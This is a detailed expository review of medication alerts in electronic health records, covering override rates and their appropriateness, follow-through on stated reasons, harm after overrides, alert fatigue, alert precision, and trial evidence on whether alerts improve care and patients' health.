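Researchers use a statistic called kappa to measure how well the reviewers agree, correcting for agreement by chance. Suppose two reviewers each approve 80% of overrides at random, without reading any charts. They will still give the same verdict on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa would be 0 for that pair and 1 for a pair that always agreed. In the studies in Poly and colleagues' review that report kappa, it ranges from 0.79 to 0.97, which is very high.

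But high agreement only shows that the reviewers applied the criteria the same way. If the criteria are too strict or too lenient, both reviewers will make the same mistake.

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices in and around Boston. The hospital group had already removed many low-value warnings, but clinicians still overrode 60% of the remaining alerts that required a response. The researchers sampled 496 overrides, eight from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. A physician and a pharmacist screened them, mainly by drug pair, and judged 68.2% appropriate, a figure that depends heavily on the criteria used.

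Under the screening rules, an override was inappropriate if the drug pair raised the risk of certain serious conditions. One was serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of the chemical messenger serotonin. The rules gave the example of fluoxetine (an antidepressant) with sumatriptan (a migraine drug), which some doctors prescribe together deliberately because they consider the risk very small. The panel rejected 34 overrides for serotonin syndrome alone. If it had accepted them, it would have judged 75% of overrides appropriate rather than 68%.

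The criteria can also be too generous. In many studies, reviewers accept "will monitor as recommended" as a good reason for overriding an alert, so their judgment depends partly on what the clinician promises to do later.

### Whether the monitoring took place

The most common override reasons in Poly and colleagues' review are "will monitor" and "patient has tolerated before". Clinicians usually choose them from a short menu, and often they give no reason. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.4 million alerts from Saudi Arabia, where clinicians overrode 95%. The study found no recorded reason for 37.7%. When the menu requires an answer, clinicians who choose "will monitor" may really plan to monitor the patient, or they may just be closing the window the quickest way.

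Slight and colleagues checked. For each override that had passed the first screening, a pharmacist went through the patient's record to see whether the clinician had done what the chosen reason implied. The results were as follows:

| Stated reason | What counted as follow-through | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | The clinician ordered the relevant test within a set time | 43 of 121 (35.5%) |
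| Will adjust dose as recommended | The clinician changed the dose as advised, or monitored and adjusted if the alert named no dose | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | The patient had taken the newer drug for at least five half-lives, long enough for its level to settle | 63 of 78 (80.8%) |

Nearly two-thirds of the promises to monitor had no matching test in the record. Across all the stated reasons, clinicians followed through in 214 of the 338 cases that had passed the screening. Those 214 cases are 43% of the original 496 overrides, whereas 68% had looked appropriate before follow-through was checked.

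Experience did not help. Staff physicians followed through on 67 of their 143 overrides (47%), while the other prescribers managed 147 of 195 (75%).

This sample exaggerates the problem in one way, because it includes only the prescribers who overrode most often, and tests done at outside clinics might be missing from the record. But the time limits for monitoring were lenient. For the 14 overrides involving warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the pair from the example of the 72-year-old woman, an INR test within three weeks counted as monitoring. Her doctor planned a test in a few days, but a test on day 20 would also have counted, although by then she would probably have finished the antibiotic and might already have bled.

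"Patient has tolerated before" was a more reliable reason for overriding alerts, but past tolerance doesn't always mean a drug is safe. Poly and colleagues describe a patient with a recorded reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin. A clinician overrode the alert because the patient had supposedly taken the drug without trouble, and the patient developed a rash.

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that some of the reasons clinicians entered for overriding an alert deferred to another party, although other users often can't see these reasons. If the woman's doctor enters "pharmacy to monitor INR" and the pharmacist never sees it, the monitoring may not happen.

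### Harm after overrides

Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review compared harm after appropriate and inappropriate overrides, and all five found more harm after inappropriate ones. The best-known result comes from Adrian Wong and colleagues, who followed 2,448 overrides in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. In the 1,636 cases where the patient then received the drug, reviewers who did not know whether the override had been judged appropriate looked for harm linked to the alert. They found 16.5 harmful events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, an odds ratio of about 6.

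This supports the idea that the reviewers' criteria identify riskier orders, but the sixfold difference should be interpreted cautiously. The reviewers classed 52 of the 56 harmful events as possible rather than definite because the patient's illness might have caused them. In 36 cases the event was a long QT interval, a finding on the heart tracing that is linked to a higher risk of a dangerous rhythm. The researchers counted a corrected interval above 500 milliseconds as harm even if the patient felt nothing.

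The patient's QT interval before the new drug was also one of the criteria for judging whether an override was appropriate. An override for a patient who starts at 490 milliseconds is more likely to be judged inappropriate than one for a patient who starts at 420, and the first patient is also more likely to pass 500 whatever the doctor prescribes. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness but not for the starting interval, so some of the sixfold difference may be due to differences in patients' starting intervals.

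At least one of the events was a cardiac arrest rather than a reading on a heart tracing. The patient arrived with a QT interval of 535 milliseconds and was already taking ritonavir, an HIV drug. A clinician overrode an interaction alert to add trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, while the patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient died a few days after the arrest. The reviewers thought the drugs might have contributed.

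The published rates also imply that about 43 of the 56 events followed overrides that the reviewers had judged appropriate. Each of these overrides was much less likely to be followed by harm than an inappropriate one, but there were far more of them. If clinicians had avoided every inappropriate override in the study, most of the recorded harm could still have happened.

Dose alerts provide weaker evidence. Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, studied high-dose warnings in the same hospital's intensive care units. Clinicians overrode 93.0% of them, and reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate. Harm followed 5.0% of the inappropriate overrides that led to a dose and 1.3% of the appropriate ones. The paper reports this difference as highly significant, but the 5.0% is one patient out of 20,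 and the 1.3% is 10 out of 791. If those 11 events had occurred at random among all 811 orders, the chance of at least one falling in the group of 20 would be about one in four.

One of the ten patients harmed after an appropriate override was taking high-dose trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for pneumocystis pneumonia. The override was reasonable because treating the infection required that dose. The patient's potassium then rose to a dangerous level, and clinicians treated it and stopped the drug.

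In the dose study, patients received the drug after 62.9% of the appropriate overrides but only 12.6% of the inappropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or other prescribers caught many of the mistakes. If so, the low rate of harm is partly due to these later checks, and a hospital without a pharmacist on duty at night could not count on the same result.

Other reviews from the same hospital found little harm. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care, which found seven adverse drug events in the sample reviewed. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, found none after 43 overrides of alerts for drug pairs that clinicians are never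 supposed to combine. That is reassuring, but with only 43 cases, the true rate could still be about 7%.

Intensive care patients are sicker than most, which raises their risk of harm, but staff also watch them closely. The larger intensive care study followed patients only while they were in hospital, so it could have missed harms that develop slowly, such as muscle damage from a statin. Its results may not apply to someone who goes home with a week of antibiotics and no blood test.

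### Bad alerts and careless clinicians

A high override rate could mean that the alerts are useless or that clinicians ignore good advice. The rate alone can't distinguish the two. Imagine three hospitals, each with 100 alerts and 90 overrides:

| Hospital | Unsafe orders among the 100 | Orders that clinicians change | Unsafe orders that go ahead | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 unsafe ones | 0 | 100% |
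| B | 40 | 10 unsafe ones | 30 | 67% |
| C | 10 | 10 safe ones | 10 | 89% |

All three hospitals have an override rate of 90%. Clinicians in Hospital A respond correctly to every alert from a poor system, while those in Hospital B ignore most of the good warnings. In Hospital C, clinicians stop ten good treatments and let every unsafe order through. Reviewers who looked only at overrides would still judge 89% of Hospital C's to be appropriate, because they would never see the alerts that clinicians wrongly obeyed.

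In 2012, Allison McCoy and colleagues proposed a framework in *JAMIA* that deals with part of this problem by separating overrides that the clinician can justify from failures to follow a sound alert. The framework requires researchers to judge the alert as well as the clinician's response.

Kidney alerts at the Boston hospital show why that matters. In the intensive care units, reviewers judged 27% of kidney-alert overrides appropriate under the hospital's own older software and 87.5% after the hospital moved to a commercial system. The increase probably came from worse alerts rather than more careful doctors. The older system had kept its kidney alerts specific, while the commercial one added warnings about electrolytes such as potassium. These warnings made up half of the kidney overrides in the later study, and Wong and colleagues considered them clinically insignificant.

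Differences between clinicians are just as hard to interpret, because those who override more alerts are not necessarily more careless. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, found that 40 prescribers, about 7% of the total, received almost half of the kidney alerts. They overrode 90.5% of those alerts, while the other prescribers overrode 70% of theirs. When the researchers reviewed a sample of overrides, the frequent overriders had only slightly fewer appropriate ones than their colleagues.

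The definition of an override can change the measured override rate. Most software logs an alert as accepted if the clinician cancels the order. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, the researchers noticed that many physicians cancelled an order and then entered it again. They therefore counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override, which reclassified some alerts that had appeared to be accepted.

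Clinicians sometimes do the opposite and dismiss an alert but follow its advice. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. It came from a randomised trial in 15 primary care clinics that compared physicians who saw the alert with physicians who didn't. Those who saw it overrode it 59.6% of the time, most often with "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". The alert appeared as soon as they opened the patient's record, and one physician complained, "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

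In the alert group, 49.9% of patients received an order in line with the recommendation, compared with 34.6% in the group without alerts, so the alert was more successful than its override rate suggests. Some physicians apparently closed the alert, examined the patient, and then ordered the treatment themselves.

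## What is alert fatigue, and why are most alerts false alarms?

Clinicians and researchers often blame high override rates on alert fatigue, in which too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, wear people down until they dismiss good warnings along with bad ones. People use the term much more often than they try to measure the fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found that only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue. That review, by Kane-Gill and colleagues, used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. By that measure, a ward with twice as many alerts has twice the fatigue, even if its staff respond correctly to every one.

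Ray and colleagues propose measuring the responses instead. Researchers would establish a baseline, the share of alerts that clinicians handle appropriately, whether by following a sound warning or overriding a poor one. Fatigue would be a statistically significant and lasting fall from that baseline, after allowing for other causes. For example, a fall from 80% of alerts handled appropriately in spring to 60% in every month from September on would count as fatigue, but a dip during two weeks of winter flu would not.

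Ray and colleagues call the proposal hypothetical, and it would take reviewers a lot of time, because they would have to read charts for the alerts that clinicians followed as well as those they overrode. Only three of the 22 reviews even reported how many overrides were appropriate. A hospital that switched on its alerts ten years ago also has no baseline from before fatigue set in. The measure would also miss anyone who never paid attention to the alerts. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said there was "no fatigue involved" because staff didn't rely on the alerts in their record system.

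High override rates can have causes other than alert fatigue. Ray and colleagues point to an outpatient study in which drug interaction alerts had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. They argue that clinicians who were simply tired of alerts would override every type at a similar rate. The clinicians may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions, or it may have been poorly explained in the alerts. In that case, showing the severity more clearly might help more than cutting the number of alerts, which could also remove warnings that patients need. The argument isn't conclusive, because tired clinicians could still learn to recognise certain types of alert and dismiss only those.

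### Rare errors and broad rules

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms when unsafe orders are rare. Suppose doctors write 10,000 orders, of which 1%, or 100, are unsafe. A check with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of those. If its specificity is also 90%, it lets through 90% of the 9,900 safe orders and flags the other 990. The doctors see 1,080 alerts, of which 90 are right, so precision is 8.3% and 11 of every 12 alerts are false alarms.

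Catching more of the unsafe orders hardly changes this. With perfect sensitivity, precision would be 100 ÷ 1,090, or 9.2%. Specificity matters far more:

| Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 95% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |
| 99% | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| 99.1% | 90 | 89 | 50.3% |
| 99.9% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

For half of the alerts to be right, the check can raise only 90 false alarms among 9,900 safe orders, which requires a specificity of about 99.1%.

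Precision also depends on which orders the software checks. The original check would give 900 true alerts and 900 false ones if 10% of the orders were unsafe, but 9 true alerts and 999 false ones if only 0.1% were. A hospital can improve precision by running the same rule only on high-risk patients. This may be one reason clinicians overrode only 37% of the NSAID alerts that appeared solely for patients with a particular genetic result.

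Many rules, by contrast, also flag drugs that are only related to the one they are meant to catch. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, only 9.7% of the alerts were for a drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest were for a drug in the same class or a more distantly related one. One example is an alert for furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed water, in a patient with a recorded allergy to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. More than half of the alerts were for opioids, and the most common recorded reactions included itching and nausea, which opioids often cause without any allergy. Patients who triggered any alerts triggered an average of about 11.

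Some alerts are false because their designers didn't think through how staff work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that told doctors to verify a new patient's list of home medicines. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another, meant to help nurses identify suicidal patients, used diagnoses such as depression from the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for admission.

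### When a warning is worth showing

An alert that is usually wrong can still be worth showing if the occasional correct one prevents serious harm. The break-even point depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the order is unsafe.
- H is the harm averted if the clinician heeds a correct warning.
- e is the chance that the clinician heeds it.
- C is the cost of interrupting the clinician over a safe order.

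With probability p the order is unsafe, and the warning averts e × H of harm on average. With probability 1 − p the order is safe, and the warning costs C. The warning is worth showing when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × e × H > (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p × (C + eH) > C, and therefore

p > C ÷ (C + eH).

Suppose the harm from an unsafe order is 100 times as bad as a false interruption, so that C = 1 and H = 100. If clinicians heed 80% of correct warnings, the threshold is 1 ÷ 81, or 1.2%. If they heed only 10%, it rises to 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%.

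The check in the previous example had a precision of 8.3%, which lies between these two thresholds. If clinicians heed 80% of its correct warnings, its 90 true alerts avert 90 × 0.8 × 100 = 7,200 units of harm, while its false alarms cause 990 units. If they heed 10%, the true alerts avert only 900 units, and the hospital would do slightly better to switch the check off. Fatigue lowers e, so an alert that was worthwhile when clinicians read it can do more harm than good once they stop, even if the software is just as accurate.

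C should include more than the few seconds it takes to close a window. Clinicians sometimes obey a false alert and cancel a good treatment. A false alert may also make them less likely to heed the next alert. If each false alert lowered e by 0.0001 for the next 90 correct warnings, the expected loss would be 0.0001 × 90 × 100 = 0.9 units, nearly as much as the loss from the interruption itself. These numbers are invented, but they show how a hospital can approve a series of alerts that each look worthwhile and still end up with alerts that clinicians ignore.

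The threshold falls as the potential harm rises. With H = 1,000 and e = 0.8, a warning is worth showing if the chance of danger is above about 0.12%. Clinicians seem to reason similarly. One of the 15 clinicians interviewed at Brigham and Women's Hospital for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) said that false positives were "tolerable" for more serious problems.

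Applying a threshold is easier when the software scores each alert instead of giving a yes or no. The method in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* scores how unusual a decision about a patient's care is. About 25% of its weakest alerts were correct, compared with 66% of the stronger ones. A hospital could show only strong alerts for minor risks, but also show weak ones when the patient might die.

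### Overload or habit

The best way to restore clinicians' attention to alerts depends on why they stopped paying attention. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have time to sort, so they miss the useful alerts among the useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert after seeing it repeatedly. Hospitals can address overload by showing fewer uninformative alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

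The study used the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, they received about 1.27 million reminders, for example about a vaccine that was due, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, on average. It was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning alerts the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. Acceptance rates did not differ measurably with the number of patients or visits a clinician had.

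These results are consistent with clinicians being overloaded by the alerts themselves rather than by a long working day. But the study compared clinicians with one another, and those who receive more reminders may have patients for whom the reminders are less useful. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more of their reminders, the opposite of what overload would lead us to expect. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this reflects an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take. Acceptance of the drug alerts themselves could hardly fall, because physicians accepted only 0.2% of them and nurse practitioners 0.9%.

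The test of desensitisation was much weaker, because only six new reminders had enough data. Acceptance of one, for flu vaccination in older patients, peaked early and then dropped, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the other three showed no clear pattern. Ancker and colleagues concluded that the data did not support desensitisation. But a typical clinician in the study received more than 4,000 reminders a year and may have become desensitised to reminders in general before any of the six appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study of alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

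A later study, *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022), found signs of this more general numbness. It tracked one passive prompt at UCLA Health in California for three and a half years, across 55,649 visits to 418 physicians. The prompt appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression, and the physician could add a diagnosis, open a guideline or record what had been done.

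At first, physicians responded to 50–60% of the prompts. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts at the same visit doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2, and over the following months the response rate gradually declined. The decline began before the hospital upgraded its record system and before the Covid-19 shutdown. After adjustment for differences between patients and physicians, the chance of a response depended strongly on how many alerts of any kind, apart from drug alerts, the physician had seen in the previous 90 days:

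| Alerts seen in the previous 90 days | Adjusted chance of a response |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 39.3% |
| 125–333 | 42.0% |
| 334–720 | 31.5% |
| More than 720 | 19.8% |

The odds of a response in the busiest group were 0.38 times those in the quietest. Competing alerts during the same visit mattered less. The adjusted chance of a response was 35.2% with no competing alerts and 29.7% with three or more. Ancker and colleagues may therefore have been right that clinicians don't tire of one particular alert, but months of exposure to alerts in general may still wear them down.

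Murad and colleagues came close to the measure that Ray and colleagues propose. They found a lasting decline from a baseline, but they counted clicks rather than appropriate responses, so a physician who ignored the prompt but started treatment anyway would count as not responding. Also, no one randomly assigned physicians to see more alerts.

Doctors can also learn from repeated prompts. *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (Shao, Choudhary and Majumdar, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in India in which doctors who saw passive prompts about major drug interactions made 8.6% fewer interaction errors. The study also found that, over time, these doctors learned to avoid the errors instead of tuning out the prompts.

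### Severity tiers

One way to reduce the burden is to sort alerts by severity and reserve the most disruptive form for the most dangerous orders. A doctor might have to respond to a warning about a potentially fatal drug combination but see only a coloured line for a minor interaction.

Some evidence suggests that severity tiers make clinicians more likely to accept alerts, but it is weak. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (2022), a review of 60 articles, includes a study of 50,788 interaction alerts in which clinicians were more likely to accept those with a higher severity level (odds ratio 1.74), but they might have taken the more dangerous interactions more seriously without any label. In another study, prescribers accepted alerts four times as often after a hospital introduced severity tiers. The hospital had also changed how the alerts looked, tailored them and adjusted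 the time period over which the software checked for each drug, and any of these changes could explain the increase. Tiers also depend on accurate severity ratings, and commercial databases often disagree about which interactions are major.

### Sending alerts to pharmacists

A hospital can also send alerts to someone other than the prescriber. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on drug alerts. Pop-up windows that interrupted the prescriber were by far the most common design and the least successful. Prescribers accepted 38.67% of the advice from pop-ups, compared with 61.57% from the alternatives. Of the designs the review compared, including severity tiers and mandatory override reasons, only sending alerts to pharmacists appeared to raise acceptance.

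That comparison is based on 22 studies, but only seven tested an alternative to pop-ups. In four of these, the alerts went to pharmacists. In two, prescribers received faxes or letters, and in one, prescribers could start the check themselves. The pharmacist studies covered areas such as antibiotics and kidney dosing, so their results may not hold for other alerts.

Hussain and colleagues excluded studies that counted only clicks in the alert window, because clinicians may dismiss an alert and follow its advice later. In three studies, researchers also searched the charts for later changes and found much higher acceptance rates, in one case 47% rather than 18%. But a chart search also counts changes the doctor would have made without the alert.

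The review suggests several reasons why pharmacists might do better than pop-ups. They are more polite, doctors already consult them about drugs, and they discard irrelevant alerts before contacting anyone. Discarding irrelevant alerts can make a large difference. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) cites a study of the PharmaCheck screening tool in which filtering by pharmacists raised precision from 20.1% to 71%. That would reduce the number of alerts a doctor receives for each real problem from about five to about 1.4.

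The pharmacist still has to read all the original alerts. The hybrid system in the same paper, which also sends its alerts to pharmacists, had a precision of 13.6% to 57.1%, so at the low end a pharmacist would review about seven alerts to find one problem. The paper presents this as an acceptable trade-off for missing fewer errors. Pharmacists can suffer from alert fatigue too, and a rise in precision doesn't show how many valid alerts they discarded.

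### Removing and rewriting rules

Hospitals can also remove alerts or move the information to a better place. The Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes a hospital where an alert reminded intensive care nurses to turn their patients every two hours, often before they had finished recording the last turn. The hospital put the reminder in the nurses' task list, where they could also record each turn, and later switched the alert off. It also rewrote a lead screening alert that had checked for an order instead of a result and had missed tests done in the clinic.

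Removing weak alerts can lead clinicians to pay more attention to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which a hospital retired irrelevant alerts and pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* summarises a study in which a hospital hid interaction alerts of intermediate severity, and acceptance of the remaining interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. But the number of alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461, so clinicians accepted about 400 alerts before the change and about 170 after it. If the two periods were equally long, the number of orders that clinicians changed in response to alerts fell by more than half. Whether patients were worse off depends on how many of the changes that clinicians no longer made would have been worthwhile.

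*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* provides stronger evidence. It describes a trial in intensive care units that limited interaction alerts to high-risk drug combinations. Patients received 12–14% fewer of these combinations, and staff properly monitored more of those that remained. Some units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the benefit may have come from adding good alerts rather than removing bad ones.

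The override rate alone is a poor guide to which alerts a hospital should remove. *Best Practices for Medication Alerts*, guidance from the American Medical Informatics Association, recommends continuously reviewing alerts that clinicians frequently override. It suggests looking at drug pairs that doctors combine on purpose, such as aspirin and a beta-blocker in patients with coronary artery disease. But if the hospital in Nanji's study had removed its kidney alerts because clinicians kept overriding them, it would have lost warnings that the reviewers thought clinicians were nearly always wrong to override.

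Allergy alerts seem easier to cut, since so many concern drugs that the patient has already taken. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* estimates that hospitals could safely suppress 52–70% of them. The higher figure counts every alert for a patient who had received the drug before, including patients who took it only before staff recorded the allergy, some of whom may have reacted to that earlier dose. The lower figure is safer because it covers only patients who received the drug after staff had recorded the allergy. Even so, the study did not establish that these patients tolerated the drug, and nobody tested what would happen without the alerts.

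### Machine-learning filters

A machine-learning filter is meant to identify individual alerts that aren't worth showing. AHRQ PSNet's *The potential for leveraging machine learning to filter medication alerts* summarises a study at one academic medical centre in which such a filter could have reduced alerts by 54%.

The value of that reduction depends on which alerts disappear. In the earlier example of 1,080 alerts, a 54% cut would hide 583. If only five of those were true alerts, 85 true and 412 false alerts would remain, and precision would double to about 17%. If clinicians heeded just 10% of true alerts, the hospital would avert 50 fewer units of harm but avoid 578 units of interruptions. If the filter hid alerts at random, it would remove about 49 of the 90 true alerts and leave precision unchanged.

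A filter that learns from past overrides also wrongly treats every override as correct. If clinicians have routinely ignored a good kidney warning, the filter learns to hide it, and they lose the chance to reconsider. *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024), from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, describes a more cautious approach. Researchers trained a model on two years of data to predict which alerts users would dismiss, then examined how it made its predictions to suggest changes to the alert rules. Pharmacists and doctors can read a proposed change and reject it, which is difficult with a filter that hides alerts one at a time.

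Other hospitals use machine learning to generate the alerts themselves. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) tested MedGuard, which looks for mismatches between drugs and diagnoses. MedGuard raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and clinicians accepted 56.55% of the alerts. Some accepted alerts only led the doctor to add a missing diagnosis, which improves the record without changing the treatment.

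Sheba Medical Center in Israel reports a larger reduction with MedAware, the system that flags unusual prescriptions. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026), MedAware generated nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's old rules, and the alerts were five times as clinically relevant and caused more than eight times as many prescribing changes. If the last figure is a rate per alert, as seems likely, MedAware led to less than a tenth as many changes in total. The same paper describes a study at two Boston medical centres, where the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. The two kinds of software largely catch different problems, so a hospital that replaced its rules with MedAware could lose some valid warnings while gaining others.

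## Do alerts improve care or patients' health?

To find out whether alerts do any good, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians receive alerts with similar patients whose clinicians don't, because an override rate doesn't measure benefit.

Most of these studies measure care, which for the woman on warfarin could mean whether her doctor ordered an extra INR test. Fewer measure health, such as whether she had a bleed. Some report a result in between, such as her INR, which indicates her risk of bleeding but doesn't affect how she feels.

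### Effects on care

Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled 108 studies of on-screen advice to doctors. Of these, 94 assigned the advice at random, and the other 14 used an arbitrary rule, such as whether a patient's number was odd or even. The analysis counts 122 trials because some studies made more than one comparison, and it covers 1,203,053 patients and 10,790 clinicians.

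On average, the advice raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group 39.4% of patients received that care, so with the advice about 45% would receive it, or roughly one more patient in 17. Even when Kwan and colleagues used only the best result from each trial, the average gain was 8.5 points.

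These trials included reminders about vaccines and record-keeping as well as checks on orders. For prescribing alone, the average gain across 68 trials was 4.4 points. Nearly three-quarters of the trials in the review took place in outpatient clinics, so the averages are a weaker guide to results on hospital wards.

Results varied far more than chance would explain, and a quarter of the trials reported gains of 10 to 62 percentage points. Gains were about 14 points larger in trials with children, and about 3 points larger where few patients had already been getting the recommended care. But these two factors together explained almost none of the variation. Kwan and colleagues concluded that achieving a worthwhile improvement is still largely a matter of trial and error.

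Gains were 4.8 points larger in trials where the software made clinicians give a reason for declining the advice, but those trials may have differed from the rest in many other ways. Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, avoided this problem by reviewing 66 studies that each compared decision support with and without a particular feature. Only one study qualified for their main analysis of required responses, and in it the requirement changed adherence by just 0.1 points. Showing advice automatically rather than on request made a difference of at least 20 points. None of the features made much difference to patients' health, although about two-thirds of the studies had a high risk of bias.

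In an editorial published with Kwan's review, Sarkar and Samal called the performance of these systems disappointing and urged a change of direction. They also noted that the review may have missed promising new designs by excluding studies from places where randomisation was impractical or unwelcome. According to an NHS pharmacy service's summary, SPS's *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, the editorial attributed the poor results to the difficulty of building innovative and safe tools inside commercial record systems. The review offers little support for that explanation, because Kwan and colleagues found no association between larger gains and mature systems that hospitals had built themselves.

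### Effects on health

Only 30 of the trials in Kwan's review reported yes-or-no clinical results, such as whether patients reached a blood pressure target, had a bleed, returned to hospital or died. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. The median is the midpoint of very different results, not a pooled estimate of one effect. In the trials that reported blood pressure readings, the median change was a 1 mm Hg fall in the lower number and a 1 mm Hg rise in the upper one, which together amount to no benefit.

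We should expect a small effect on care to produce a small effect on health. Suppose an alert leads doctors to give a drug to six more patients in every 100, and the drug prevents a stroke in one of every 20 people who take it. The alert then prevents 6 × 1/20 = 0.3 strokes per 100 patients. That would be well worth having across a whole health system, but most trials are too small to detect it. If the drug prevents a stroke in only one of every 200 people, the same alert prevents 0.03 strokes per 100 patients, which may not be enough to justify the interruptions.

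Kwan and colleagues similarly argue that a few extra vaccinations per hundred patients can matter a great deal, because vaccines clearly prevent disease, but that a small rise in adherence may not justify another alert when the recommendation has a weaker link to health. They also describe an alert that fails because it addresses the wrong concern. A pop-up about the approved uses of a broad-spectrum antibiotic appears while a doctor is trying to keep a very sick patient from getting worse. The doctor will probably close the window, because they are not thinking about antibiotic resistance in the wider population.

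### Why other reviews are more favourable

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, published in October 2025, reaches a more favourable conclusion. Of its 69 studies of alerts at the moment of prescribing, 58 (84%) found that prescribing improved. Seven of the 11 studies that reported patient outcomes found a benefit, and the review concludes that better prescribing leads to better health.

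Much of the difference comes from the kinds of study each review accepted. Kwan and colleagues required a control group studied over the same period, whereas 56 of the 69 prescribing studies compared one period with another, usually before and after a hospital switched on its alerts. If the hospital also hired two ward pharmacists that year, any improvement they made could be wrongly attributed to the alerts. Only 12 of the 56 accounted for seasonal changes. Fifty of the 56 (89%) reported better prescribing, compared with eight of the 13 randomised trials (62%).

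The 2025 review also counted favourable studies instead of estimating the size of the benefit. A two-point improvement counts as much as a 30-point one, so the tally is consistent with the modest average that Kwan and colleagues found. The review acknowledges that studies with good results may also be more likely to be published.

Whether an alert counts as successful also depends on the outcome measured. The trial of the near-hard stop on warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is one of the eight successful randomised trials because doctors prescribed the two drugs together less often, but the alert delayed treatment for four patients who needed the antibiotic immediately. Only two of the seven studies that found better patient outcomes were randomised. A Canadian trial found a lower risk of injury, and the Dutch trial that limited interaction alerts in intensive care to high-risk combinations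 also found shorter intensive care stays. These results are encouraging, but 58 of the 69 studies reported nothing about patients' health.

Alerts that compared a drug with a laboratory result improved prescribing in 9 of the 11 studies where the review could isolate that type of alert. Dose-range checks did so in 6 of 7 such studies, but drug interaction alerts, which often ignore the patient's circumstances, did so in only 5 of 10.

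AHRQ reviewed other reviews and found moderate-strength evidence that computerised ordering with decision support reduces medication errors, and low-strength evidence that it prevents adverse drug events. Some of the pooled reductions were large, at 54% to 92% for errors and 35% to 53% for adverse drug events, but most of the underlying studies had no control group.

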